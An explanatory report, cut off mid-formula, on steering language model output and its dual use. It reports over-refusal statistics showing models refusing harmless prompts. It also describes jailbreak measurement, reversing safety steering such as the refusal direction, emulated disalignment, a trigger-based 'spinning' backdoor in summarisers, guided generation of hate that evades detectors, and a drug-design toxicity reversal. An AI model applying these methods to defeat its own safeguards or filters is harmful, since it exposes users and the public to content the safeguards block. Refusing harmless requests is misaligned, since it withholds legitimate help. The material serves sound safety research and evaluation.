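# How methods for steering language model output serve both alignment and attack

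## How a language model's output is steered, and what dual use means here

Controllable generation methods act while a language model produces text, giving its output a chosen property, such as a topic, a tone, a format or the absence of insults, without retraining the model. Developers use these methods to make models safer, but other people have used them, often with very small changes, to make models comply with harmful requests. Some techniques that began as attacks now serve as safeguards.

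### From scores to text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, for how well it would fit next. A function called softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which yields probabilities that add up to one. The program running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, an early steering method, write as

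$$p(X)=\prod_{i} p(x_i \mid x_0,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

If the program always takes the most probable token, the same prompt gives the same text every time. More often, it samples tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it concentrates them on the most probable tokens. Because sampling is random, the same request may get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next.

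A base model has only been trained to predict text from a large corpus. It continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently refuse requests. Developers then train it further, most commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, as *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes it, people state which answers they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn a higher predicted reward. The result is an aligned model, which answers most requests and refuses harmful ones. A jailbreak is any input or intervention that makes an aligned model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse.

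### Four points of control

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, divides control during generation into prompting, manipulation of the model's internal states, and decoding algorithms. An earlier survey, *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), divides it in much the same way, and adds that decoding methods either modify the probabilities or apply rules to the choice of words. These two kinds of decoding method need different access, so this report counts them separately, for a total of four points of control.

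Prompting is the simplest way to steer a model's output. A user writes instructions, or the company deploying the model puts hidden instructions (a system prompt) before the user's text. The user needs only the ability to send ordinary queries.

A program can also steer output by changing the token probabilities, raising some of the model's logits and lowering others before a token is drawn. The program needs access to these values, but many commercial interfaces return only text or the probabilities of a few top candidates. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that combines the probabilities of two models. It needs the distribution over the entire vocabulary, and the two models must share a vocabulary. In practice this favors open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

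A program can instead restrict which tokens the model may produce. At each step, it sets the probability of any token that would break a given grammar or format to zero. Anyone who runs the model can do this. Some providers also sell it as a feature for customers whose software can only read a fixed format. These customers can restrict the output without seeing the model's probabilities or weights.

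The last point where output can be steered is inside the network. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, carries a running vector of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to that stream shifts everything the later layers compute. This requires the model's weights or control of the machine that runs them. *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, observes that such access is usually unavailable for the most popular models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets this access, along with access to the other three points.

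All four methods take little expertise and computation compared with training. Ball and Hackemann rate control during generation as requiring low to moderate expertise and negligible to moderate computation, whereas filtering the data on which a model first trains requires "high" expertise and "very high" computation. They also call control during generation the most superficial kind, because it leaves the model's underlying knowledge unchanged. Their ratings concern system prompts and safety filters, so they apply only roughly to steering vectors, but all four methods change the model's output without removing what it has learned.

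### The formula that most methods share

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a complete reply, and $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the original model gives that reply. Let $s(x,y)$ be a score for the wanted property: how polite the reply is, say, or how safe. Most steering methods aim, exactly or approximately, at the distribution

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\lambda\, s(x,y)\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\lambda\, s(x,y)\big).$$

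The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of control, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. When $\lambda=0$, the result is the original model.

For example, suppose a model refuses a certain request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and let $s$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. With $\lambda=2$, the refusal's weight becomes $0.9\times e^{2}\approx 6.65$ against 0.1 for compliance, so the probability of refusal rises to about 98.5%. With the same score but $\lambda=-2$, the probability of refusal falls to about 55%, and with $\lambda=-4$ it falls to about 14%.

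Several familiar methods are special cases of this formula. Dathathri and colleagues aim for the distribution $p(x\mid a)\propto p(x)\,p(a\mid x)$, where $x$ is now the text and $a$ is an attribute such as positive sentiment. This is the general formula with $\lambda=1$ and the logarithm of a classifier's probability as the score. A grammar is the extreme case in which $s$ is zero for permitted texts and minus infinity for all others. Steering vectors fit more loosely, because they are meant to produce the same kind of shift but nobody writes down a score for them. Prompting does not fit, because it changes only the prompt and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

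The formula also describes what alignment training aims at. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, explains that a model trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. For a policy $\pi$ (the model under training), a reward $r$ and a penalty weight $\beta$, the quantity to maximise is

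$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p).$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another; it is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. Now take $p^*$ with $s=r$ and $\lambda=1/\beta$. Writing out the definitions and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p^*).$$

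The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $p^*$. So the best policy is the steered distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as an update of beliefs, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the form of the result to the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

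Training and steering thus aim at the same target, but training changes the weights while steering changes how replies are drawn. In practice, both only approximate it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that practical RLHF algorithms optimise substitutes for this objective. Steering cannot compute $Z$, which is a sum over every possible reply, so it corrects one token at a time or searches. Steering too hard also degrades the text. Dathathri and colleagues found that text steered towards a higher classifier score soon drifts into improbable nonsense if left unchecked, so they added their own KL term to limit the drift. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, describe the same dilemma for steering vectors, where one fixed strength gives too little control on some inputs and damages coherence on others.

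The derivation does not require $\lambda$ to be positive or $s$ to measure anything good. Zhou and colleagues use the difference between an aligned model's log-probabilities and its base model's as a safety score, then reverse its sign, which leaves the algebra unchanged.

### Dual use and three forms of reuse

EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's export rules, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military purposes, including software. This definition is a poor fit for language tools such as a classifier of rude sentences. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed researchers in language technology, instead defines dual use by intent, as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that their makers developed without harmful intent. It leaves out unintended secondary harms. An older definition in the same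 field, by Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit, is nearly the reverse, describing dual use as the "unintended consequences of research". Both senses matter for steering, because a model with weakened refusals is just as unsafe whether someone weakened them by accident or on purpose. In terms of the formula, a method can acquire a second use in three ways.

Sign inversion keeps the score and reverses the sign of $\lambda$. Unlike the other forms of dual use, it gives the attacker a tool that the defender built. The term comes from *The AI Alignment Paradox*, which raises the concern that a model with a cleaner internal separation of good from bad is also easier to flip from one to the other. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) constructs steering vectors for safety and warns that reversing their sign may increase unsafe behaviour. The best-known candidate for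 inversion is the refusal direction, a direction in activation space whose removal makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

A change of target keeps the method and replaces the score $s$. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools". In their example from training, China's internet regulator reportedly requires model providers to keep 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The technique is ordinary refusal training with a different list. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) notes that the developers of Constitutional AI, a training method based on written principles, acknowledged that their work also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". Defenders can also take an attacker's search procedure and give it a protective objective. Withholding a particular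 safety vector would hinder sign inversion but do little against a change of target, because the new user supplies their own score.

Someone who steers a model towards a harmless property, such as a warmer tone, can unintentionally make refusals rarer. According to the formula, when $\lambda$ is small, the probability of compliance changes by about $\lambda$ times the covariance between $s$ and compliance under the original model. So if warmer replies to harmful requests are also more likely to be compliant, steering towards warmth raises compliance. How often real models show such correlations is an empirical question.

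### How researchers count attacks and refusals

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, according to a judge. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model with written instructions. False refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. Safety work has to report both rates because a model that refused every prompt would be harmless but useless, as *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out.

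Percentages of either kind are mostly not comparable across papers, and one reason is that the number of tries differs. Papers often count a request as a success if any one of $K$ responses succeeds. If each try works independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% after 392 tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison in which an attack that resampled answers under many decoding settings scored 0.89, against 0.31 for an attack that optimises a string of characters appended to the request. The first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open-weight model, sampled 50 responses to each at a very high temperature, and got a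 success rate of 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study of that model had reached 0.88. The judges in the two studies were not identical, so the gap itself means little, but anyone claiming that an attack is clever should first show that it beats repeated sampling of unmodified requests.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. Translating the requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases when judged by keyword matching, 62.7% when judged by a trained classifier, and 2.7% when judged by a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. One reason for the gap was that 31 of one model's 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, so they contained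 no refusal phrase but gave no help. The classifier was stricter than the language model on an attack that wraps the request in nested fiction, finding no successes compared with the language model's 37.3%.

Comparing judges with people gives some idea of which to trust. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. On the harder set, which leaves out explicit refusals, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but when it marked an answer as a successful attack, people agreed only 64.7% of the time. The best judge, JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores each, reached 95.2% agreement and wrongly marked 3.9% of failed attacks as successful.

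Even a fairly accurate judge can manufacture a difference between two systems. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that are equally unsafe, at $\alpha=0.5$, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. One measures 0.46 and the other 0.60. The arithmetic works out if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Different styles of answer could easily produce such a gap.

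Test sets of harmful prompts can include requests that are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an existing study and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps among them. They judged that one of the ten prompts on political activities clearly violated the provider's policy, seven were borderline and two did not violate it.

False refusal rates depend just as heavily on the test set. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as questions about how to kill a Python process, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. In 2023, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) screened six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August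 2026. They refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the same safe prompts, which leaves the test little room to show further improvement. On FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, the same six models refused between 15.2% and 45.2%.

Jordan also found that a single refusal rate can combine the decisions of three layers: a filter that stops a request before or during generation, the model's own written refusal, and a filter on the finished output. For Anthropic's Opus 5, the first filter accounted for half of all refusals across 7,664 prompts. Steering acts on the model, so a vector that removed every written refusal would leave both filters in place. An attack success rate measured on downloaded weights is therefore weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed on the same model behind a provider's interface.

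## Guiding generation with attribute classifiers

Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), by Dathathri and colleagues, combines an ordinary language model, $p(x)$, with an attribute classifier, $p(a\mid x)$. The classifier, usually a much smaller model, estimates how likely a text $x$ is to have an attribute $a$. Because neither model depends on the other, a developer can steer one language model towards many attributes by swapping the classifier. Other people can just as easily plug in their own classifier, or use the developer's to steer in the opposite direction.

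Dathathri and colleagues tested the method on a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a base model from 2019, with two kinds of attribute model. One is a list of topic words, whose score is the logarithm of the total probability the language model gives those words as the next token. The other is a single-layer classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute, which takes the average of the language model's final activations over the text as input. The researchers trained one classifier on film reviews to detect sentiment and another on internet comments to detect toxicity.

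### Following the gradient

Once a transformer has processed a token, every layer stores two vectors for it, a key and a value, which the model consults when it processes later tokens. PPLM leaves the weights alone and edits these stored vectors. Write $H_t$ for everything stored up to step $t$ and $\Delta H_t$ for the edit, which starts at zero. Before each new token, the program runs the model forward, computes the classifier's score (the logarithm of its probability for the attribute), and works backwards to the gradient $g$, the direction in which a small edit raises that score fastest. It then takes a step in that direction:

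$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly the division normalizes the gradient's length. With $\gamma=1$, every step has length $\alpha$. After 3 to 10 steps, the program runs the model again with the edited vectors, draws a token, and repeats the process for the next token.

The classifier has to score a token that the program has not yet sampled, and random sampling has no gradient. PPLM therefore feeds the model an average of all tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), weighted by the tokens' probabilities. This average doesn't correspond to any real token, so the estimate is biased, but it changes smoothly with the edit, so it has a gradient.

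Two further terms keep the text fluent. The KL penalty adds to the gradient a pull back towards the original model's next-token distribution, with a weight of 0.01 in most experiments. The program also mixes the edited distribution $\tilde p$ with the original $p$ before drawing:

$$x_{t+1}\sim\frac{1}{\beta}\,\tilde p_{t+1}^{\,\gamma_{gm}}\;p_{t+1}^{\,1-\gamma_{gm}},$$

where $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\gamma_{gm}$ usually lies between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the edited model gives two tokens a probability of 0.1 each, while the original gives 0.1 to the first and one in a million to the second. With $\gamma_{gm}=0.9$, the first keeps a weight of 0.1 and the second falls to about 0.03. These safeguards have limits. At ten times the usual step size, a passage about potatoes steered towards science collapsed into the word "experiment" repeated over and over.

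### A shared root with adversarial attacks

Without the fluency terms, PPLM would be close to an attack on its own classifier. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier gives it a label a person would reject, and Dathathri and colleagues put the nonsense that unchecked steering produces in this category. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020), which applied PPLM to a chatbot, likewise describes the mixing step as a way to avoid adversarial generation.

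PPLM also resembles attacks in how it optimises. It optimises greedily, one token at a time, and Dathathri and colleagues compare this to two earlier papers on attacks. The first introduced HotFlip, which uses a classifier's gradient to find a word swap that changes the label the classifier assigns. In the second, Eric Wallace and colleagues optimised short trigger strings that made GPT-2 continue with racist text. Gradient searches for jailbreak prompts later developed from the same line of work.

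### One classifier, two directions

For a classifier with two classes, sign inversion is exact. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the attribute, so that $p(a\mid x)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Then

$$\nabla\log p(a\mid x)=\big(1-p(a\mid x)\big)\nabla z,\qquad \nabla\log\big(1-p(a\mid x)\big)=-\,p(a\mid x)\,\nabla z.$$

The two gradients differ only in sign and length. With $\gamma=1$, which PPLM used for its trained classifiers, the division removes the difference in length, so the first step towards toxic text is the negative of the first step away from it.

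Dathathri and colleagues used one classifier to steer text toward either very positive or very negative sentiment. They started passages with 15 neutral openings, such as "The potato", and generated 45 passages for each target. They compared four procedures, with and without steering, each using either one sample or the best of ten as ranked by the classifier. Human annotators judged whether each passage had the target sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

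| Procedure | Positive target | Negative target | Average | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, one sample | 3.7% | 34.8% | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Unsteered, best of ten | 28.1% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered, one sample | 41.5% | 37.8% | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered, best of ten | 74.8% | 72.6% | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The headline rise from 19.3% to 73.7% thus combines the effects of ranking and steering. Ranking ten unsteered samples did slightly better than steering a single one, and did so without the loss of fluency. Steering helped most when the target was rare to begin with, raising positive passages from 3.7% to 41.5% but negative ones only from 34.8% to 37.8%. Similarly, in the topic experiment, only 11.1% of unsteered passages were on the chosen topic, and ranking raised that to just 15.8%, whereas steering alone raised it to 46.9%. As with jailbreaks, steering should be compared with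 repeated sampling, which is a strong baseline when the model already produces the wanted text fairly often.

To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues followed the negative gradient of the toxicity classifier, this time without ranking. Four volunteers labelled the results. The method is related to Wallace's adversarial triggers, but it undid most of their effect. With nine of the triggers as openings, the average share of toxic passages fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. The effect was smaller and less consistent when the openings only named an ethnic or religious group. The toxic share fell from 10% to 6% for openings that named Asian people and from 12% to 4% for Jewish people, but rose from 8% to 10% for Black people. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that nearly the same mechanism could make a model more toxic, but judged that the work would do more good than harm overall.

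### Scoring every next token with Bayes' rule

PPLM is slow, because each token requires several passes forwards and backwards through the model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, removed the gradient. A direct alternative would append each candidate token to the text and run a classifier on the result, but with a vocabulary of more than 20,000 tokens that means more than 20,000 classifier runs per step. GeDi instead uses a small language model that has learned to write under two labels, or control codes: a wanted one $c$ (say, non-toxic) and an unwanted one $\bar c$ (toxic). One pass under each code gives the probability of every possible next token, and Bayes' rule turns these into the probability that the text so far, including the candidate token, belongs to the wanted class:

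$$P(c\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t}P(x_j\mid x_{<j},c)}{\sum_{c'\in\{c,\bar c\}}P(c')\prod_{j=1}^{t}P(x_j\mid x_{<j},c')}.$$

The program then reweights the large model's distribution:

$$P_w(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)\propto P_{LM}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,P(c\mid x_t,x_{<t})^{\omega}.$$

This is the general formula applied one token at a time, with $\lambda=\omega$ and the logarithm of the class probability as the score. In practice, Krause and colleagues also adjust for text length and discard some tokens with a low class probability.

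Suppose the text so far is neutral, so that both codes are equally likely. A token with probability 0.02 under the non-toxic code and 0.08 under the toxic code gets a non-toxic class probability of 0.2, while a token that is equally likely under both gets 0.5. With $\omega=2$, their weights are 0.04 and 0.25, so steering makes the first token about six times rarer relative to the second. The user can reverse GeDi without new training by exchanging the codes, which changes the weights to 0.64 and 0.25 and makes the first token about two and a half times more common relative to the second.

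Comparing the codes also cancels whatever they have in common. A guide trained on film reviews gives words like "cinematic" a high probability under both the positive and the negative code, so those words gain no advantage and the guide can steer text unrelated to films. Krause and colleagues had annotators rate continuations of book openings for positivity on a scale from 1 to 5. Unsteered text from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL averaged 3.18. A 345-million-parameter guide raised the average to 3.65 when steering toward positive text and lowered it to 1.98 when steering toward negative text, a larger shift even though the mechanism was exactly reversed. PPLM averaged 3.53 and 2.62, respectively.

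For the toxicity test, Krause and colleagues took openings from toxic internet comments and kept those that were hard for a separate classifier to label, since these might lead to aggressive continuations without being plainly toxic themselves. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), 100 unsteered passages averaged 1.45. Two versions of the guide lowered the average to 1.17 and 1.13, about two thirds of the way to the minimum. Ratings of linguistic quality did not fall.

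GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, against 0.060 for the unsteered model and 3.116 for PPLM. A 256-token passage therefore takes about 24 seconds with GeDi and 13 minutes with PPLM. GeDi also needs less access to the large model, because it uses next-token log-probabilities and doesn't need activations. The published code includes a version that steers GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface. *DExperts* (2021) kept this low-compute form of control but took the signal from the difference between two language models instead of a classifier.

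These toxicity results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-2 had no refusal training, whereas developers train current aligned models to avoid such text. A classifier can also filter finished outputs without guiding generation. If a program redraws every reply that the classifier rejects, the result is the same extreme case of the general formula as a grammar.

### Attacking detectors to improve them

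Krause and colleagues suggested that people may be able to generate text with any attribute they can accurately classify. If so, any detector of harmful text could also be used to help generate it. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used a toxicity detector this way to create training data that would improve it. Toxicity detectors of the time often flagged harmless sentences that mentioned minority groups and missed hateful ones that contained no slurs. Hartvigsen and colleagues had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half hateful and half benign.

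GPT-3 generated most of the statements from prompts alone, by imitating the example sentences in them. For 14,174 statements, about 5%, a method called ALICE also used a classifier to guide generation. ALICE is a beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the best. It ranks them by an equally weighted sum of the language model's log-probability and the log-probability of a class under HateBERT, an existing hate speech detector. When the example sentences are hateful, ALICE favours text that HateBERT classifies as benign, to find hate that the detector misses. When the examples are benign, it favours text that HateBERT classifies as toxic, to find false alarms.

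Hartvigsen and colleagues compared guided and unguided generation on 125 prompts. HateBERT misjudged 26.4% of the guided statements and 16.8% of the unguided ones. But guidance towards the benign label also made the text less hateful. Human annotators found 67.7% of unguided statements from hateful prompts toxic, against 40.3% of guided ones, and average toxicity on a five-point scale fell from 3.75 to 2.97. Guidance therefore made some of the hate harder for the classifier to detect and removed some of it. When ALICE instead pushed statements towards the toxic label, human readers still judged 92.1% of them benign. Raising a classifier's score can change the text as intended or merely exploit the classifier's mistakes, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

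Training on the new data improved the detectors. Hartvigsen and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random toxic text above a random benign one, where 0.5 is chance. On three collections of human-written text, HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71, from 0.60 to 0.67 and from 0.47 to 0.66. Classifier guidance accounted for only a small part of the improvement. When they trained two detectors separately on guided statements and on an equal number of unguided ones, the guided statements gave better results in four of six tests on human-written text, by 0.01 to 0.03, and worse results in the other two. Training on both sets together gave the best results, but it also used more data.

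ALICE works just as well for someone who wants to get hateful text past a filter. Hartvigsen and colleagues warned that bad actors could use their methods to spread machine-generated hate speech, and reported that their statements got past five publicly available detectors. A majority of annotators thought a human had written 90.5% of the machine-written test statements. Hartvigsen and colleagues still released the code and data, arguing that ignoring the possibility of misuse would not remove it. OpenAI's interface restricted them slightly. It did not give log-probabilities for the full vocabulary, so ALICE chose from the top 100 tokens at each step.

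*Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) describes a milder defensive use. The researchers applied PPLM-style edits to a model that normally reproduces its input, so that it rewrote reviews to mention a place. A place name should not change whether a review is favourable, so they added each rewritten review, with its original label, to the training data of a simple sentiment classifier. Accuracy rose from 89.9% to 92.0% on Yelp reviews and from 90.1% to 91.2% on film reviews. They did not train the classifier on rewrites from rival methods, so part of the gain may come from having more examples. Their rewrites were more fluent than those of HotFlip, a rival method, but less close to the original wording.

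### Writing a classifier's preferences into the weights

Classifier guidance adds computation at every token, but a developer can avoid repeating it by using guided outputs as training data. Madotto and colleagues found PPLM too slow for live conversation, so they used it to generate sample dialogues and then trained small add-on modules, called adapters, on them. Each adapter added less than 1.5% to the model's parameters and gave it one style or topic with almost no extra computation per reply. Because the steering was now stored in a small set of trained parameters, anyone could copy and share it.

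Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, trained a classifier's preferences into a model for a hostile purpose. Their attacker wants a model that summarises news accurately but turns favourable whenever an article mentions a chosen name, the trigger. The attacker has no collection of slanted summaries to train on, so a sentiment classifier supplies the signal. The summariser's output is a set of word probabilities, and the attack feeds the classifier probability-weighted blends of word embeddings, much as PPLM does. The training loss balances four aims:

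$$\ell=\alpha L_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{spin}}+\frac{1}{c}\big(\alpha L'_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)L'_{\text{spin}}\big).$$

The first two terms reward accurate summaries of ordinary articles and the chosen sentiment in summaries of articles with the trigger. The last two, which have smaller weights, keep summaries accurate when the trigger is present and discourage the chosen sentiment when it is absent.

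On BBC articles, the share of summaries classified as positive rose from 41.2% to 65.3% when the trigger appeared, and was 40.3% without it. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, fell only from 41.7 to 40.2, so a routine quality check would probably miss the change. When a toxicity classifier replaced the sentiment classifier, the share of toxic summaries rose from 31.3% to 48.9%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used public classifiers and did not modify them.

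The size of these effects is less certain than it appears from the figures, because each model was evaluated with the classifier used to train it. In Madotto and colleagues' chatbot experiments, 73.3% of PPLM's replies had the intended attribute according to the classifier that guided them, but 49.5% did according to separately trained classifiers. For the adapters, the figures were 96.5% and 70.0%.

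The slant can also spread to other models. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added the slanted summaries to a clean model's training data, that model produced positive summaries for 53.7% of articles with the trigger. They also proposed a defence that requires no access to the model's weights. The defender inserts names from a list of possible triggers into test articles, measures how far each name shifts the meaning of the summaries, and looks for outliers. In a trial with 40 company names, this identified the trigger in all three slanted models, but the method can only find a trigger that is on the list.

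### Reversing a penalty in drug design

A widely discussed sign inversion took place outside language modelling. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) described an experiment with a generative model for designing medicines. Such a model proposes molecules and scores them, penalising predicted toxicity. The experimenters turned the penalty into a reward. The project began as a thought experiment, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

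The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that the model generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. They included known chemical warfare agents and new structures with higher predicted toxicity. Nobody synthesised or tested any of them, so the actual toxicity of the new ones is unknown. The review concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the system and how productive the resulting search was. Both follow from the design of the software, which needed little more than a change of sign to redirect.

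## Combining the token probabilities of two models

GeDi compares a small model's predictions under two labels, converts the comparison into a class probability, and reweights a large model with the result. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) skips the conversion to a class probability. It trains one small language model, the expert, on text with a wanted property and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite property, then adds the difference between their logits to the logits of the model being steered. Later researchers replaced the expert and anti-expert with an aligned model and its base model, which many developers release together. This substitution made the method easy to reverse.

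### Experts and anti-experts

Let $z_t$ be the steered model's logits at step $t$, and $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ those of the expert and the anti-expert. DExperts draws the next token from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t+\alpha(z_t^+-z_t^-)\big)\;\propto\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^+(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

This is the general steering formula applied to one token, with $\lambda=\alpha$ and the logarithm of the ratio as the score. The token in the GeDi example has probability 0.02 in non-toxic text and 0.08 in toxic text, a ratio of 1/4. With $\alpha=2$, it becomes 16 times rarer relative to a token to which both models assign equal probability, compared with about six times under GeDi. A large ratio could make a token likely even if it makes no sense in context, so the program first discards every token outside the steered model's own most probable 90%.

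To reduce toxicity, Liu, Sap and colleagues trained one specialist on about 1.4 million non-toxic internet comments and the other on about 160,000 toxic ones. They gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 harmless openings (1,000 for PPLM, because it is slow), generated 25 short continuations of each, and scored them with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger model, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing.

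| Method | Openings with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, small specialists | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large specialists | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Human raters saw a much smaller difference, picking the steered text as less toxic only 10% more often than the unsteered text. One reason is that the raters compared random single continuations, while the table counts the worst of 25. If all openings were equally risky, a 52% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean about a 3% chance for each, so most pairs the raters saw probably contained nothing toxic.

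The specialists needed only about 650 toxic comments, or three minutes of training on one graphics processor, to match GeDi. They also work on a model whose weights are private. On a version of GPT-3 that exposed only its top 100 token probabilities, they reduced toxic openings from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Liu, Sap and colleagues tested sign inversion on sentiment, using one model trained on about 4,000 favourable film reviews and another on about 4,000 unfavourable ones. Given neutral openings, unsteered GPT-2 wrote positive text half the time. The share rose to 94.5% with $\alpha=3.2$ and fell to 3.8% with $\alpha=-3.2$, and both settings reduced fluency by almost the same amount. They warned that the same technology could automatically generate hateful or extremist text.

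### The gap between two models as a reward

Section 1's formula for the best aligned policy can also be read backwards. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, solve it for the reward:

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{align}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so the difference between the two models' log-probabilities ranks replies exactly as the reward would. This lets anyone who can query both models score a reply without seeing the developer's reward model. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this works however the developer trained the model, because any fine-tuned model is the best policy for some reward. The recovered reward therefore reflects everything that fine-tuning changed, including safety, tone, format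 and mistakes.

Emulated fine-tuning, a method from Mitchell and colleagues, applies the effect of fine-tuning a small model to a large one. For example, it takes the difference in log-probabilities between the 7-billion-parameter chat and base versions of Llama 2 and adds it to the log-probabilities of the 70-billion-parameter base version. The result approximates a large chat model without the need to train one. With GPT-4 as the judge, it achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that comes from replacing the small chat model with the large one. Mitchell and colleagues also trained one small model only for helpfulness and another only for harmlessness. By combining the differences from these two models in varying proportions, they could adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness while the model was running.

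Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, turned the gap into a dial for a single pair of models. They wanted to find the best KL penalty without training a new model for each candidate value, and showed that the per-token mixture

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\lambda h_t^{\text{align}}+(1-\lambda)h_t^{\text{ref}}\big]$$

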